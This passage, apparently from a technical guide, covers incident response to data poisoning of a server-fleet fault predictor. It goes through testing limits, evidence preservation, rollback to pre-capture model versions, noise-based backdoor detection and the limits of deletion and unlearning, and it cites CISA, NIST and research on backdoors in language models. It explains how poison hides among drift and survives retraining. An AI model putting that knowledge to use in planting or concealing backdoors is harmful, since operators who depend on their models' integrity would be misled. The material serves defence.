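The trials have to be independent. Nearly identical records from one server tend to pass or fail together, so a test made up of ten batches of 30 such records is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials without a miss only put the limit on the miss rate at 26%.

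The operator also has to define what counts as a trial. If each trial is a single record, a miss rate just under 1% could let almost 200 of 20,000 false records through. If each trial is a whole attack, an attacker who makes one independent attempt a week against a 1% miss rate has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²).

Testing 300 whole attacks, each lasting 12 one-hour rounds, would take 3,600 hours, or 150 days on one machine. An operator who has time to test only 30 should quote the 9.5% limit.

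The limit applies only to attacks of the kind tested. If the 300 trials cover ten kinds of attack with 30 trials each, the limit for any one kind is again 9.5%. A real attacker also doesn't pick methods at random from the operator's list, and may look for one that works. Testing still helps, as Vassilev and colleagues argue about adversarial testing in general, because it can close off many routes and make attacks harder, even though it can't prove that no route remains.

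### Stopping updates and preserving the evidence

When an alarm looks serious, the operator first stops updates to both the model and the screen, unless the false alarm guard has already done so. The operator must also decide whether to keep using the current model. If its predictions automatically take servers out of service, a person can approve each removal until the investigation ends.

Next, the operator should copy the raw data before routine deletion removes any of it. The copy should include rejected and quarantined records, labels, the feature-extraction program and the screen's settings. The operator should keep suspicious telemetry records where no training program can read them, because they are the main evidence of who sent what. *AI Data Security* advises that "suspicious data should not be stored", but this advice is about datasets an organisation is preparing to take in. It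 is reasonable for a file from the internet, which the organisation can refuse.

### Finding the first affected version

Each model version needs a list of the records it was trained on, along with the code, settings and random seed. Otherwise nobody can tell later which versions were trained on data from a captured server.

Suppose somebody captures the 40 servers in week 20, the model starts to pass faulty servers in week 31, and the alarm comes in week 36. The last version trained entirely before the capture is number 19. Versions 20 to 30 would pass a test for the bad behaviour, but they also learned from false records, too few to show in the test. Behaviour tests help estimate when the attack began to work, but which version to trust depends on the training records and the date of the capture. If that date is uncertain, the operator should go back to a version trained entirely before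 the earliest plausible date.

The AWS guidance *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends versioning data and models so that customers can return to a known good version, and comparing every new model with earlier ones on consistent test data. The advice is sound, though it also promotes Amazon's own products.

A restored model needs the feature program it was trained with. If a feature has since changed from "disk errors per hour" to "disk errors per day", version 19 will receive numbers about 24 times as large as those it was trained on. Version 19 is also 17 weeks old by the time of the alarm, so the operator should test it on recent records from inspected servers. If it performs badly, a few simple rules written by engineers may be safer for a while.

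### Tracing the poisoned records

If the records are authenticated, the operator can list everything the suspect servers sent, revoke their keys and look for other servers with the same administrator password. If the only evidence is a wrong prediction, Vassilev and colleagues mention poison forensics, which traces an attack on the deployed model back to the training records responsible.

Tracing is harder when the system is also changing. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, point out that a few poisoned samples can hide among many that genuine drift has made unusual. They propose a test that works on a model that may already contain a backdoor. The test adds random noise of several sizes to an input and records the model's average raw score for "malicious" at each size. If L(0) is the score without noise and L(m) the average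 with noise of size m, the test computes

|L(m) − L(0)| / |L(0)| × 100%.

If noise moves a score from −4 to +2, the change is 150%. Scores should change most for inputs with a trigger, because the noise damages the trigger and the model reverses its answer. They should change less for inputs affected by drift, and least for familiar inputs.

Yudin and colleagues tried this on network traffic and Android programs, and they describe their preliminary results as showing strong signals that separate poisoned samples from drift. The noise has to be strong enough to break the trigger but too weak to disrupt the model's response to everything else, and the right amount will differ between kinds of telemetry. Dividing by L(0) also exaggerates changes for inputs near the model's decision boundary. For example, a harmless input whose score moves from 0.1 to 0.3 shows a change of 200%.

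### Why deleting the flagged records may not be enough

After deleting the flagged records, the operator has to retrain the model, and poisoned records that the screen missed can reintroduce the same behavior. *Potion* (2024), a study of removing poison from image classifiers, reports that full retraining without the identified poison fails because the undiscovered samples bring the trigger back. Its experiments poisoned between 0.2% and 2% of the images. If an investigation found 80% of the poison in a dataset that was 2% poisoned, the remaining 0.4% would be twice the smallest share in the study.

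Suppose the fleet's screen flagged 12,000 of the 20,000 records that the 40 captured servers sent last week. If the operator deletes only those, the remaining 8,000 will make up 21% of the records about that hardware type, alongside 30,000 from the 60 honest servers. The operator should instead delete everything the captured servers have sent since the earliest plausible date of capture. This will remove some genuine records too, but the honest servers still supply examples of that hardware.

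Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. Exact methods retrain from the beginning or from a saved intermediate state, while approximate ones adjust the model's parameters directly. The 2024 survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* calls unlearning an intuitive way to recover from poisoning.

Unlearning methods have had mixed results so far, even when the defender knows exactly which records are poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) tested such methods on a CIFAR-10 image classifier poisoned with either wrong labels or a backdoor, and their success varied considerably with the attack and its setting. One method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of wrongly labelled images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. According to *Potion*, just one earlier method had shown even limited success when only part of the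 poison was identified. Approximate unlearning is mainly attractive for models that cost too much to retrain, which isn't the case for a fault predictor that the operator retrains every week.

### Rebuilding the model and checking its effects

The rebuilt training set should start with records from before the attack and later records from sources the operator has checked. It should also include the confirmed rare events, after a check that none came from the captured servers. If the screen learned from data collected during the poisoned weeks, it needs a new baseline. Before releasing the new model, the operator should repeat the earlier tests and add the discovered attack to them.

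The poisoned versions may also have affected other systems. *AI Data Security* warns that bad data can compromise the model trained on it and other models that rely on that model. In the fleet, another model might use the fault predictor's output to learn when to order spare disks.

The operator also needs to check past decisions, and can do so by running the older, trusted version on the same inputs and comparing the predictions. If poisoned versions scored 2,000 servers a week for eight weeks, there are 16,000 predictions to compare. Suppose the predictions differ in 300 cases, including 240 that the poisoned versions labeled "healthy" and the trusted version labels "about to fail". Technicians should inspect the servers in those 240 cases first. Some will turn out to be healthy, because the trusted version also makes mistakes.

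### Official guidance and the evidence behind it

The American cybersecurity agency CISA announced the joint guidance *AI Data Security* on 22 May 2025. Its intended readers include federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The guidance recommends sanitising data before every training or fine-tuning run, and verifying and validating the system each time new data or user feedback enters the model. It says that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering the web-scale data behind foundation models, and calls that filtering a best-effort task. It lists incident response planning among an operator's duties but gives no procedure for testing a screen or rolling back a model.

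Its recommendation to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided these are few, now looks doubtful for backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' later experiments on language models, the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor barely changed as the amount of clean text grew.

The NIST taxonomy gives more weight to evidence. Vassilev and colleagues write that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data than when the poisoning is stealthy. They also note that most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers and fixed triggers. They cite an experiment on malware classifiers, a case much closer to telemetry, in which two well-known filters failed against backdoor attacks that used correctly labelled samples. But the taxonomy is voluntary, and it deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide what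 to deploy given this evidence.

Newer official work deals more with response. NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on 16 December 2025 and invited comments until the end of January 2026. According to KPMG's summary, the draft proposes that response plans cover containment (for example, disabling a model's autonomy), analysis of model logs, and restoration of validated versions. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* adds that organisations should define in advance the conditions for disabling autonomy.

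NIST is also considering changes to its general incident response guide, as Nelson described in May in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In workshop slides, NIST proposes separate work on attacks against AI systems and on misuse and malfunction, and asks whether the existing guidance is sufficient. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, has published its own *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), which includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data.

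Researchers have tested the filters in this guidance far more than the recovery steps. Neither *AI Data Security* nor AWS reports a trial of how long an operator takes to find the first affected version, or how often the restored version is clean. An operator can measure both by rehearsing the rollback in the isolated copy, where the tester knows exactly when the false records began.
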